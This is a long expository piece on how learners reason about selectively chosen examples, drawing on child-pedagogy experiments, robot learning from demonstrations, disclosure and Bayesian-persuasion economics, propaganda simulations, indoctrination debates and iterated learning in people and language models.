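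The games also help explain why human teachers rarely use near-identical pairs, such as the two emails on either side of a spam threshold. In an earlier experiment with shapes that were hard to tell apart, people chose teaching examples well away from the boundary. The model also chooses examples well away from the boundary once it allows for learners who misjudge what they see.

### Preschoolers and a squeaking toy

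Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, built a real version of the squeaking toy from coloured pipes. It had four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked when pulled, a light, a pad that played music and a mirror that reversed the viewer's face. In the first experiment, 85 children aged four and five at a science museum were each introduced to the toy in one of four ways.

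In the lesson, the experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked and pulled the tube twice. In the interrupted lesson, she did the same, then said she had to stop and do something else. In the accident, she said she had just found the toy and seemed to set off the squeak by chance. The remaining children saw no demonstration. Every child then played alone for as long as they liked.

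The second experiment, with 64 children, repeated the lesson and added three situations that the child watched from about two metres away. In these, the experimenter taught another child, taught the watching child's parent, or said to herself that she liked making the toy squeak and made it squeak.

| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
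|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Lesson | 70 | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Lesson to another child | 105 | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Lesson to a parent | 84 | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| Adult pleasing herself | 125 | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

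Children who had a complete lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. The difference in playing time is less reliable, because it was small between the lesson and the accident, and the second experiment found no significant difference. But taught children tried fewer kinds of action even within the first minute, so shorter play can't fully explain why they tried and found less.

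The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison, because the teacher gave those children the same demonstration in the same friendly manner. They had reason to think the teacher might have gone on to show more, and they explored more widely.

A teacher chooses examples to suit what her pupil already believes, so a bystander should draw the same conclusions as the pupil only if she holds roughly the same beliefs. The overheard lessons test this more specific prediction. The children behaved as if a lesson given to another child applied to them but one given to their parent did not. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that children may have paid less attention when their parent was the pupil, although they learned about the squeak equally well in both cases.

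These results bear on another account of teaching, in which Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose that eye contact and the use of a child's name make infants treat what an adult shows them as generally true. In Bayesian terms, these signals would change the prior, whereas an assumption about how the examples were chosen changes the likelihood, and both could happen at once. For preschoolers, at least, such signals were not enough to narrow exploration when the lesson was interrupted, and exploration could narrow even when the child had not received the signals in person.

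*Order Matters*, by Gweon and Asaba (2018), cites similar findings in toddlers and in cultures where explicit teaching is rare. But the effect may depend on the kind of lesson. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* compares lessons by demonstration with lessons in which children explore under instruction, and argues that teaching and exploration are compatible.

### When the teacher doesn't know

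The experimenter in the museum deliberately left out the light, the music and the mirror. An adult who didn't know about them could have given the same lesson in good faith, and the children would have had the same reason to stop looking. The two equations assume that the teacher knows the truth and wants the learner to reach it. If she doesn't know about something, the learner still treats its absence from the lesson as evidence that it doesn't exist.

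In the toy calculation, a teacher who has never noticed the light will show the squeak whether or not there is a light, so her demonstration should leave the learner's belief in "only squeaks" at 1/2. A learner who assumes she is an expert reaches 4/5 after one round and goes higher after more. If he thinks there is an even chance that she has missed any light there is, he reaches only 8/13, or about 62 per cent, after one round.

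The boy with the three books about male explorers faces the same problem. His belief that explorers are always men rose from 20 to about 67 per cent when he assumed that the books were a random sample. If he decides instead that his mother picked them to show him what explorers are like, one round of reasoning about her raises his belief to about 85 per cent, because a mother who knew of women explorers would almost certainly have included one. But if she took what the shop had, he has mistaken the shop's stock for her opinion. The inference can therefore go wrong without any bad intent, though a teacher with something to hide could also exploit it.

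Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that whether to teach a child or let the child explore depends on what the teacher knows. If the teacher can show all four of the toy's functions, the child has little left to discover, but a teacher who knows only one may do better to let the child play first. Even an expert can't demonstrate what nobody has found yet, so teaching always limits discovery to some extent.

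Learners seem to keep track of how good their teachers are. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds explored a toy until they knew everything it did. For some children, the toy's only function was a wind-up mechanism. For others, a nearly identical toy also had lights, a spinning globe and music. A puppet then taught another puppet about the toy by showing only the wind-up mechanism. Children who knew that the toy did more rated the teacher as less helpful, although he had done the same thing in both cases.

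In a second experiment with six-year-olds, the teacher then showed one of a new toy's four functions. MIT News' *The whole truth* reports that children who had caught him leaving things out explored the new toy much more thoroughly than those who had seen him give a complete lesson.

Younger children are less able to guard against a teacher who leaves things out. Gweon and Asaba showed children two teachers, one who demonstrated all four of a toy's functions and one who demonstrated only one. Six- and seven-year-olds rated the less informative teacher lower regardless of which they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the fully informative teacher first, which suggests that they had trouble imagining what else a teacher could have shown. Yet four-year-olds in the museum study already explored less after a lesson, so children seem to treat omissions as evidence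 before they can reliably hold a teacher responsible for them.

Adults also consider why a teacher left something out. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 adults cartoons about a gadget with two useful functions, telling the time and the weather, and two trivial ones. The 15 versions varied which functions the teacher had discovered and which he then taught. Their model assumes that a good teacher weighs the benefit to the learner against the effort of each demonstration, and it estimates how good a teacher is from his choices. With two adjustable parameters, it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation between the average ratings of the teacher.

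People gave a teacher who showed two functions a better rating if those were the only two he knew. But among teachers who showed everything they knew, those who knew two functions still got better ratings than those who knew one, so people excused ignorance only in part.

However, the children and adults in these studies knew what the toy or gadget could do before they judged the teacher. A learner who knows only what the teacher shows can't tell whether the lesson is complete.

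### When nobody is teaching

A learner can also mistake ordinary behaviour for a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this error in robots that infer what people want by watching them. Suppose a robot has learned that it may use the pavement, but not yet whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

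The robot sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is simply going somewhere, raises its belief that grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain that it is forbidden. If grass is allowed and she was just walking, the pedagogic robot will become certain of the wrong conclusion half the time.

Milli and Dragan prove that this error is never less harmful than the opposite one. Let U be the payoff that human and robot share, such as how accurately the robot learns the human's goal. Then:

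U(teaching human, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teaching human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching human. The second holds because a human who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. Whatever the task, a robot that doesn't realize it is being taught therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes it is.

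They then tested both robots on recorded moves from 60 people, who had crossed grids of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours could be safe or cost points, so the robot had to tell apart eight possibilities. Half the people earned points only for their own moves. The rest knew that a learner would watch them, and they earned a bonus for the learner's score.

As the proof implies, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach. It did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the advantage disappeared because real people teach differently from the model.

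Part of the explanation is that some people ignored the instruction to teach or followed it only sometimes. The teaching model fit only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to fully explain the result with real people, so they must also depart from the model in other ways, which nobody has identified.

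Giving the robot a more accurate model of human teachers didn't help. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. A person has one of two goals, and most of her moves reveal which, but one move is ambiguous. One model predicts her moves better overall but treats the two goals as equally likely after the ambiguous move. Another predicts her moves less well but correctly favours one goal by two to one after that move. The robot needs the second model, because it only has to weigh one goal against the other when a move is ambiguous.

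### What the models still miss

*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar gap between real teachers and the model. The study asked 151 people to teach bead patterns. Each of 18 imaginary villages liked three patterns of two or three beads in two colours, and the teacher had to convey all three with a single ten-bead necklace.

Suppose a necklace's two colours are written as 0 and 1, and the village likes the patterns 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three patterns, but the first also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, while the second fits 46. A teacher who follows the equations will prefer the first, which is also simpler to describe.

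The teaching model matched people's choices better than random choice among valid necklaces did. It also reproduced people's preference for simple necklaces, though that preference wasn't built into it. But people's necklaces were even simpler than the model's. People tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left, as if they expected the learner to read the necklace like a line of text. Adding this habit to the model gave the best fit, while the habit alone or a preference for simplicity alone fitted less well.

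Ham and colleagues then gave necklaces to 295 learners without saying who or what had made the necklaces. Learners identified the most patterns from human teachers' necklaces, fewer from the model's and fewest from random ones. When learners had to make new necklaces, the human teachers' examples helped significantly more than random ones, but the model's did not. The task was hard throughout, and learners recovered only about one pattern in three on average. Human teachers did better than the model because they had a more accurate picture of how another person would look at a necklace.

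## Can true examples, shown selectively, mislead a rational learner?

Suppose a learner can only fit straight lines, y = a + bx, and has to learn the curve y = x². An honest teacher shows it two points on the curve. The learner finds a slope of 1 from the points at x = 0 and x = 1, a slope of −1 from those at −1 and 0, and a slope of 0 from those at −1 and 1. The slope between the points at x = p and x = q is (q² − p²) ÷ (q − p) = p + q, so a teacher who can choose any points on the curve can teach any slope. The line passes exactly through both points each time, so the learner has no sign that anything is wrong.

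More examples don't help if the teacher keeps choosing them from the same range. A thousand points spread evenly between 0 and 1 still give a slope of 1. The learner goes wrong because its hypothesis space doesn't contain the true curve, y = x². A learner that also considered curves of the form y = a + bx + cx² would recover it from any three different points.

A learner can also go wrong when the true hypothesis is among those it considers, if it doesn't know how the teacher chooses examples. Say a doctor thinks a new drug is equally likely to cure 80 per cent of patients or 40 per cent. The manufacturer introduces her to five patients, all cured. If she assumes they are a random sample, each cure should double her odds in favour of the higher figure, bringing them to 32 to 1. But a manufacturer with hundreds of patients could find five cured ones whichever figure was right, so if she knows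 it chose these five because they were cured, she should stay at even odds.

### When the selection rule doesn't matter

The teacher of the curve selects examples by input, choosing values of x while the curve determines y. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs in the examples differs from the mix the learner will meet later but the relation between input and output stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews what happens when a learner ignores the shift and picks the hypothesis that makes its examples most probable. With enough data, the learner still finds the best model if its hypothesis space contains the truth, but otherwise it may end up far from the best model in that space. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a large set of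 problems where the hypothesis space contains the truth, no algorithm can improve on this method's worst-case error rate.

A learner with too narrow a hypothesis space can partly correct for the selection by giving more weight to the kinds of example the teacher shows too rarely. Suppose she shows the line-fitting learner ten points at x = 0, ten at x = 1 and only one at x = −1. It finds a slope of 0.6. If it knows that the three inputs will be equally common later, it can count the lone point ten times, which changes the slope to 0, the best slope for those inputs. No weighting can help if she leaves out x = −1 altogether.

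The drug manufacturer selects by outcome, which is more dangerous. Rubin (1976) showed in *Inference and missing data* that a Bayesian learner may ignore the process that hides part of the data if two conditions hold. The first is that the data are "missing at random", which means that, given what the learner can see, the chance of hiding something doesn't depend on the hidden values. If the manufacturer reports on its patients in order and stops after the fifth cure, the doctor can take the reports at face value, because the decision to stop depended only on results she has seen. The second condition is that whatever governs the hiding is unrelated to what the learner wants to know. This fails if makers of weak drugs tend to report on fewer patients, because the number of patients is then evidence about the drug.

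Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that outside these conditions, a learner has to consider the pattern of what is missing as well as the visible data. Pedagogical sampling falls outside them, because a teacher who picks examples to convey what she knows also conveys something by what she omits. The conditions also don't protect a learner that lacks the right hypothesis, so the teacher of the curve can meet both of them and still teach the wrong slope.

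### Silence as bad news

A doctor who sees only the patients a manufacturer chose to show can still ask why it left out the others. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them. Suppose a used car has a grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the seller holds a certificate that proves it. Buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If they assumed that a silent seller had an average car, a 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 would get more by showing their certificates. Silence would then mean a grade from 1 to 3, or 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. The remaining 1s and 2s average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also show theirs. Buyers would then correctly take silence to mean a 1.

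Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom proved that the salesman in his game always discloses everything that matters to the buyer, provided the buyer responds sensibly to every report. He credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument in 1980.

The result requires that sellers can't forge certificates, that showing one costs nothing, and that buyers know every seller has one and wants a higher price. Suppose half the sellers have no certificate and buyers can't tell which half. A silent seller's car is then worth about 2.57 on average, because many silent sellers have ordinary cars and no certificate. Sellers with a 3 or better still show their certificates, but those with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among the sellers who have none.

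Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, say three out of ten. The salesman shows her the best three, and she assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the worst of the three. She doesn't overrate the product on average, though she knows less about it than she could. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that selection can even benefit both sides when a firm uses what it knows about a customer's preferences to decide what to disclose to her.

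Real people are less suspicious than these buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough of the senders' silence unless they got repeated feedback.

### A judge who knows the rule

The car seller chooses among facts that already exist. Someone who decides which facts come to light in the first place can steer even a learner who knows exactly what that person is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

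The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 defendants out of 100. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones.

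| Out of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge puts the probability that the defendant is guilty at 30 ÷ 60 = ½, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

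Her beliefs are still right on average, since 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Bayes' rule guarantees this average for every investigation, but it doesn't limit how the beliefs spread around it. The prosecutor benefits because the judge convicts once her belief reaches one half. He raises it to that point as often as he can and otherwise lets it fall to zero, since she would have acquitted in those cases anyway. If she convicted only when she was 90 per cent sure, he could get at most 33 convictions out of 100 (0.3 ÷ 0.9). If she set each sentence in proportion to her belief, the average sentence would be the same whatever he did.

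The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 70 of 100 cases correctly with it and would get the same number right by acquitting everyone.

The prosecutor needs to commit to a design in advance and report whatever result it produces. Kamenica (2019) notes that this commitment gives him more power than he has in other models of communication. But the outcome is the same if he publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal, because the judge can interpret his silence the way the car buyers do.

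The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge believes beforehand. If she thinks only 25 per cent of defendants are guilty, the same investigation raises her belief to just 44 per cent, so she acquits everyone. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. He can infer only that between 20 and 70 per cent of defendants are guilty, because the judge's belief in guilt lies between ½ and 1 when she convicts and between 0 and ½ when she acquits.

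### Passing on only the convenient studies

A learner who doesn't know how the examples were selected can become almost certain of something false. In 1954, a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet about smoking to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasised research favourable to the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a simulation to test whether such a strategy could work with genuine studies alone.

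In the simulation, scientists compare a familiar treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that succeeds slightly more often. They know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist gives the treatment she thinks is better to a number of patients, then uses Bayes' rule to update her belief from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Policy makers start sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on every result that makes the new treatment look worse and no others.

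Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the number of patients per study from 1 to 1,000 and the new treatment's success rate from 51 to 70 per cent. They averaged the results of 1,000 runs, leaving out runs where the scientists settled on the wrong answer. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. When the propagandist was included, the policy makers became nearly certain of the wrong answer across a wide range of settings, even though the scientists reached the right one.

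One of the settings had 20 scientists, ten patients per study and a success rate of 55 per cent. Each success there multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so it moves a policy maker one step of 1.22 towards the truth. But by chance about 26 per cent of studies have fewer than five successes, and these average three more failures than successes. If all 20 scientists are testing the new treatment, the propagandist finds about five such studies per round, which together move the policy maker back about 16 steps. A policy maker who listens to ten scientists moves forward only ten steps, so he drifts further from the truth each round. He would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 to make progress.

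Part of this effect comes from counting a study twice, once when the scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist was less effective, but the pattern was similar.

Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. At the same success rate, about 13 per cent of studies with 100 patients wrongly suggest that the worse treatment is better, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. A bigger difference between the treatments also protects the policy makers. Adding scientists often makes policy makers easier to mislead if each still listens to the same number of scientists, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

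The propagandist can also run studies himself and publish only the ones he likes. His best plan is to make them as small as possible. One study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the new treatment, but if he ran 1,000 studies of one patient each, he could publish the roughly 450 failures and none of the successes. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues conclude that he will often be more effective if he passes on other people's results, which costs little and is hard to detect.

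Industry can also select evidence by choosing which questions to fund. Tobacco companies supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, because his findings helped them obscure the role of cigarettes.

A simulation can show only that the strategy can work. The evidence that it did work comes from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose account of the industry's internal documents inspired the model. Smoking was also part of the culture, and the industry gave money to politicians, so nobody can say exactly how much selective sharing delayed regulation.

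### What protects the learner

The simulated policy makers apply Bayes' rule correctly but treat the propagandist's studies as an ordinary sample. Suppose a policy maker starts at even odds and receives five studies from the propagandist, three with four successes out of ten and two with three out of ten. Taken at face value, these studies put the odds at about 17 to 1 against the new treatment. But if the policy maker knows that 20 scientists each ran a study and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable one, he can work out that the other 15 studies had at least five successes each. The odds are then about 24 to 1 in favour. He has to know how many studies exist to work this out, just as the car buyer has to know that there is a certificate.

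Knowing the rule didn't help the judge, but having her own evidence would. Suppose she can order a separate test that gives the wrong answer in one case out of five, and she convicts only when both the test and the prosecutor's investigation point to guilt. Out of 100 defendants, she then convicts 30 instead of 60 and decides 88 cases correctly instead of 70. A prosecutor who expected the test would redesign his investigation, but the judge would still decide 80 cases correctly.

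The line-fitting learner also benefits from checking points itself. If the teacher has shown it x = 0 and x = 1 and it then checks x = −1, it finds that no line passes through all three points. Its best line, y = ⅔, misses each of them by at least a third. The learner still can't represent the curve, but it now has a reason to widen its hypothesis space.

Weatherall and colleagues recommend that policy makers hear from as many scientists as possible and compare each source's results with the others', which can expose a biased source. They also warn that some seemingly reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

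A learner without the time or skill for any of this might rely on teachers who disagree. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), found that competition may be unnecessary for a sophisticated learner who knows what evidence there could be and what each party wants. Competition isn't enough in general for a naive learner, but it can make up for the learner's lack of knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because someone then wants the truth known, whatever it is, and can prove it. Ravindran and Cui, in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), reach a similar result for persuaders who design investigations, as the prosecutor does. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, they reveal everything under most preferences.

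Rivals whose interests are not exactly opposed may reveal less than a monopoly would. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, imagine two companies, each with a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The rest buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50 per cent. Each company can choose whether to let patients find out if its drug suits them.

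If both companies keep quiet, each sells to 25 per cent of patients, and if both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival to 40, because most of the patients who always buy something learn that the revealing company's drug won't suit them and choose the other. Each company therefore does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, and the patients learn nothing. If the companies had pooled their profits, they would have revealed everything. They might also have done so as rivals if each could publish tests of the other's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is certain to leave people at least as well informed as collusion only if any single party can reveal as much as all of them together.

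Giving both sides equal time doesn't have the same effect as opposed interests. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial topics. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who passes on one study for each side to policy makers in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, because studies that favour the better treatment are stronger on average. But they never learned faster than when the journalist passed on two studies at random, and often learned much more slowly.

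### When is selective teaching indoctrination?

A history teacher might tell her class only true stories, all about their country's triumphs. Whether this is indoctrination depends on how the term is defined. *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination* (Huttunen, 2016) defines it broadly as putting beliefs into a student's mind in a way that bypasses free and critical deliberation. Philosophers have proposed identifying it by the content of the teaching, its method, the teacher's intention or the outcome.

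*Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) describes a content theory on which teachers indoctrinate when they teach an ideology. One reason to accept the theory is that ideologies present disputed doctrines as settled, which discourages open-mindedness. But lessons on why democracy is just would also count as indoctrination. Limiting the theory to false or unjustified ideologies helps little, because reasonable people disagree about which those are. The theory also has difficulty with the history teacher, because none of her stories is a doctrine.

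According to method theories, whether teaching is indoctrination depends on whether it lets pupils evaluate what they learn. These theories fit selective teaching better, because pupils can't weigh a defeat they have never heard of. The theories also explain why indoctrination seems disrespectful. But Ranalli notes that indoctrinators often teach arguments for a belief and replies to objections, so their pupils can reason about it quite skilfully. Teachers also have to get children to accept some principles of reasoning before the children can evaluate anything.

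According to the philosopher Ivan Snook, a teacher indoctrinates if she intends her pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. His criterion distinguishes a teacher who hides the defeats from one who runs out of time before reaching them. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argues that the intention isn't necessary and that the debate had neglected the learner's experience. A teacher who learned the same one-sided history at school might pass it on in good faith, and her pupils would be no better informed than if she had misled them deliberately.

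Ranalli himself defends an outcome theory, on which indoctrination makes people ignore or dismiss relevant challenges to their beliefs. By this standard, the mother who brought home three books about male explorers has not indoctrinated her son, because a single book about a woman would change his mind. But some dogmatism seems harmless. Pupils who never hear the arguments for a flat Earth may dismiss them without a thought, but a teacher who presented those arguments as one side of a serious debate would mislead the class. An outcome theorist therefore has to accept that some indoctrination is good.

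In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel thinks looking for a criterion for indoctrination is a mistake. A teacher of seven-year-olds can't present the opposing case for every flag and poster on the classroom wall, and bare walls would influence the children too. A professor of political philosophy has to decide whether to include Marx or spend the whole term on Plato, and students who take only that course can't judge her choice. Some philosophers instead look at a student's whole surroundings, including family and community, but then the same lesson may count as indoctrination for one student and not for another. Pavel concludes that people should argue openly about what schools ought to teach.

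Her examples make it hard to draw a sharp line between education and indoctrination, but the two can still differ in degree. The professor can tell her students what she left off the syllabus, why, and where they can read it, even if they can't yet judge whether she chose well.

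## Whose prior wins, the teacher's or the learner's?

Students arrive at a political philosophy course with their own opinions, so the syllabus alone doesn't determine what they conclude. Whether the teacher's prior or the learner's matters more depends on how much evidence the teacher gives, what the learner can represent, and whether the learner later teaches someone else.

### One teacher and one learner

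Suppose a child is learning one of two languages, A and B, which have different words for everything. Her prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Her teacher speaks B, but speakers of either language slip and use the other language's word one time in ten. A B word is therefore nine times as probable from a speaker of B as from a speaker of A (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so each one she hears multiplies her odds in favour of B by nine. The odds start at 1 to 4, rise to 9 to 4 after one B word and reach 81 to 4 after two, which is a probability of about 95 per cent.

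The teacher's slips lower the odds of B, but on average each word still multiplies them by about 5.8. Even a child who began at a million to one against B would need only about eight words to reach even odds. The prior counts only once, while every new word adds evidence. With enough examples, the learner will therefore settle on the teacher's target, as long as she is right about how the examples were produced and they favour the target over its rivals.

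When two hypotheses predict the same examples, hearing more of those examples can't change how strongly a learner prefers one to the other. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005) describes a learner who hears names for four objects, which we can picture as red or blue and round or square. In a rule-based language, the first half of each word gives the colour and the second half gives the shape. A memorised list of four unrelated words could happen to contain the same names. In one version of the model, each rule-based language starts out 64 times as plausible as the memorised list that matches it. Both predict the same words, so the ratio is still 64 to 1 after a million examples. A teacher could settle the matter only with an example on which the two hypotheses disagree, such as a green object.

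A learner cannot reach a conclusion outside its hypothesis space, however many examples it sees. For instance, a program that fits only straight lines cannot learn a curve.

### When each learner teaches the next

People learn a language from others who once learned it in the same way, a process researchers call iterated learning. In *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) traces the experimental method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 asked people to reproduce a story or picture from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person in a chain.

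*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of learners who all use Bayes' rule. Each learner computes a posterior from the previous learner's data, adopts one hypothesis and produces data for the next. In the main version of the model, learners sample from the posterior, so a learner who is 69 per cent sure of hypothesis B has a 69 per cent chance of adopting it. Along the chain, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis then approaches that hypothesis's probability under the prior all the learners share, whatever the first teacher believed.

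The proof first shows that a chain which has reached the prior stays there. Suppose a learner holds each hypothesis h with probability P(h). The probability that she produces data d is then

P(d) = sum over all h of P(d | h) × P(h)

This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The next learner adopts a hypothesis g with probability

sum over all d of P(g | d) × P(d) = sum over all d of P(d | g) × P(g) = P(g)

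The first equality is Bayes' rule multiplied through by P(d). The second holds because the probabilities of all the data g could produce add up to 1.

Each learner's hypothesis depends on the past only through the previous learner's hypothesis, so the hypotheses form a Markov chain. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't cycle through them at regular intervals, then by a standard theorem it has only one stable distribution, the prior, and approaches it from any starting point. Intuitively, the prior wins because it influences every learner, while the first teacher supplies only one piece of evidence.

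Now suppose that each child in the two-language example hears just one word and then teaches the next child. After an A word, she adopts A with probability 0.72 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.973. After a B word, she adopts A with probability 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.308. Her chance of ending up with A therefore depends on her teacher as follows:

- if the teacher speaks A: 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906
- if the teacher speaks B: 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374

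If p is the probability that one generation speaks A, the probability for the next is 0.906p + 0.374(1 − p). When the first teacher speaks B, the probability rises through 0.37, 0.57, 0.68 and 0.74 towards 0.8. When the first teacher speaks A, it falls through 0.91, 0.86 and 0.83 towards the same value. Within a single chain, the language keeps switching between generations, but in the long run about 80 per cent of learners speak A. The result also holds for a very large population in which each person learns from one randomly chosen person.

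People behaved much like this in an experiment on learning the relation between two quantities. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites the experiment's finding that chains of people arrived at a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relation the first person had seen.

### How long the first teacher's influence lasts

The number of words each child hears doesn't change where the chain ends, but it greatly affects how quickly the chain gets there. The table assumes that the first teacher speaks B.

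| Words heard per generation | Chance that the first learner adopts A | Generations until the distance to 0.8 halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | about 1 |
| 3 | 0.11 | about 5 |
| 10 | 0.002 | about 290 |

At 25 years per generation, 290 generations is more than 7,000 years. With ten words per learner, the learners' prior prevails only in the very long run, and few human chains would last that long, so in practice the first teacher chooses the language. If speakers never made mistakes, every later generation would speak B.

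### Chains that end somewhere else

The proof assumes that learners share one prior, sample from their posteriors, learn from a single predecessor and know how that person produces data. Smith notes in his encyclopedia entry that the outcome matches the prior exactly only in some restricted cases.

Suppose each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. A single B word makes B 69 per cent probable, so a child who hears one adopts B, and a child who hears an A word adopts A. Each generation then copies the last apart from slips, which are equally common in both directions, so the share speaking A approaches one half. The same would happen with any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9. If the prior were above 0.9, one B word could not outweigh it, and everyone after the first teacher would speak A.

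Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis can also exaggerate a prior. If half of what people say is the same in both languages, half the words give the child no evidence about which language she is hearing, and each time she chooses A because her prior favours it. The share speaking A then approaches 92 per cent, whether her prior for A was 0.6 or 0.8. Griffiths and Kalish point out that gradient training of a neural network can also count as choosing the most probable hypothesis.

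Language models differ in whether their starting data has a lasting effect. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) told a model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100. They drew ten new flips at the predicted rate, showed the model the result and repeated the process. A model that repeats the proportion it sees will drift until the flips are all heads or all tails, and its chance of ending at all heads equals the share of heads at the start. GPT-4o mini behaved this way, so its starting data had a lasting effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up around half heads wherever it started. When the task was to predict how long a man of a given age would live, the starting point didn't affect where any of the six models ended up. Whether repeating the process reveals a model's prior can therefore depend on the question as well as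 on the model.

**Learners with different priors.** When learners in a chain have different priors, those with stronger priors have more influence on where the chain settles. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) simulated a chain in which each learner heard ten sentences and judged how often speakers follow a grammatical rule. Half had a strong prior against the rule, as if they had heard eleven sentences and only one had followed it. The rest had a weak prior for it, as if they had heard three sentences and two had followed it. These priors implied rates of 9 and 67 per cent, which average 38, but the chain settled at 27. Ten new sentences outweigh three imaginary ones but not eleven, so the weakly biased learners' estimates fell from 67 to 36 per cent, while the strongly biased learners' rose only from 9 to 17.5.

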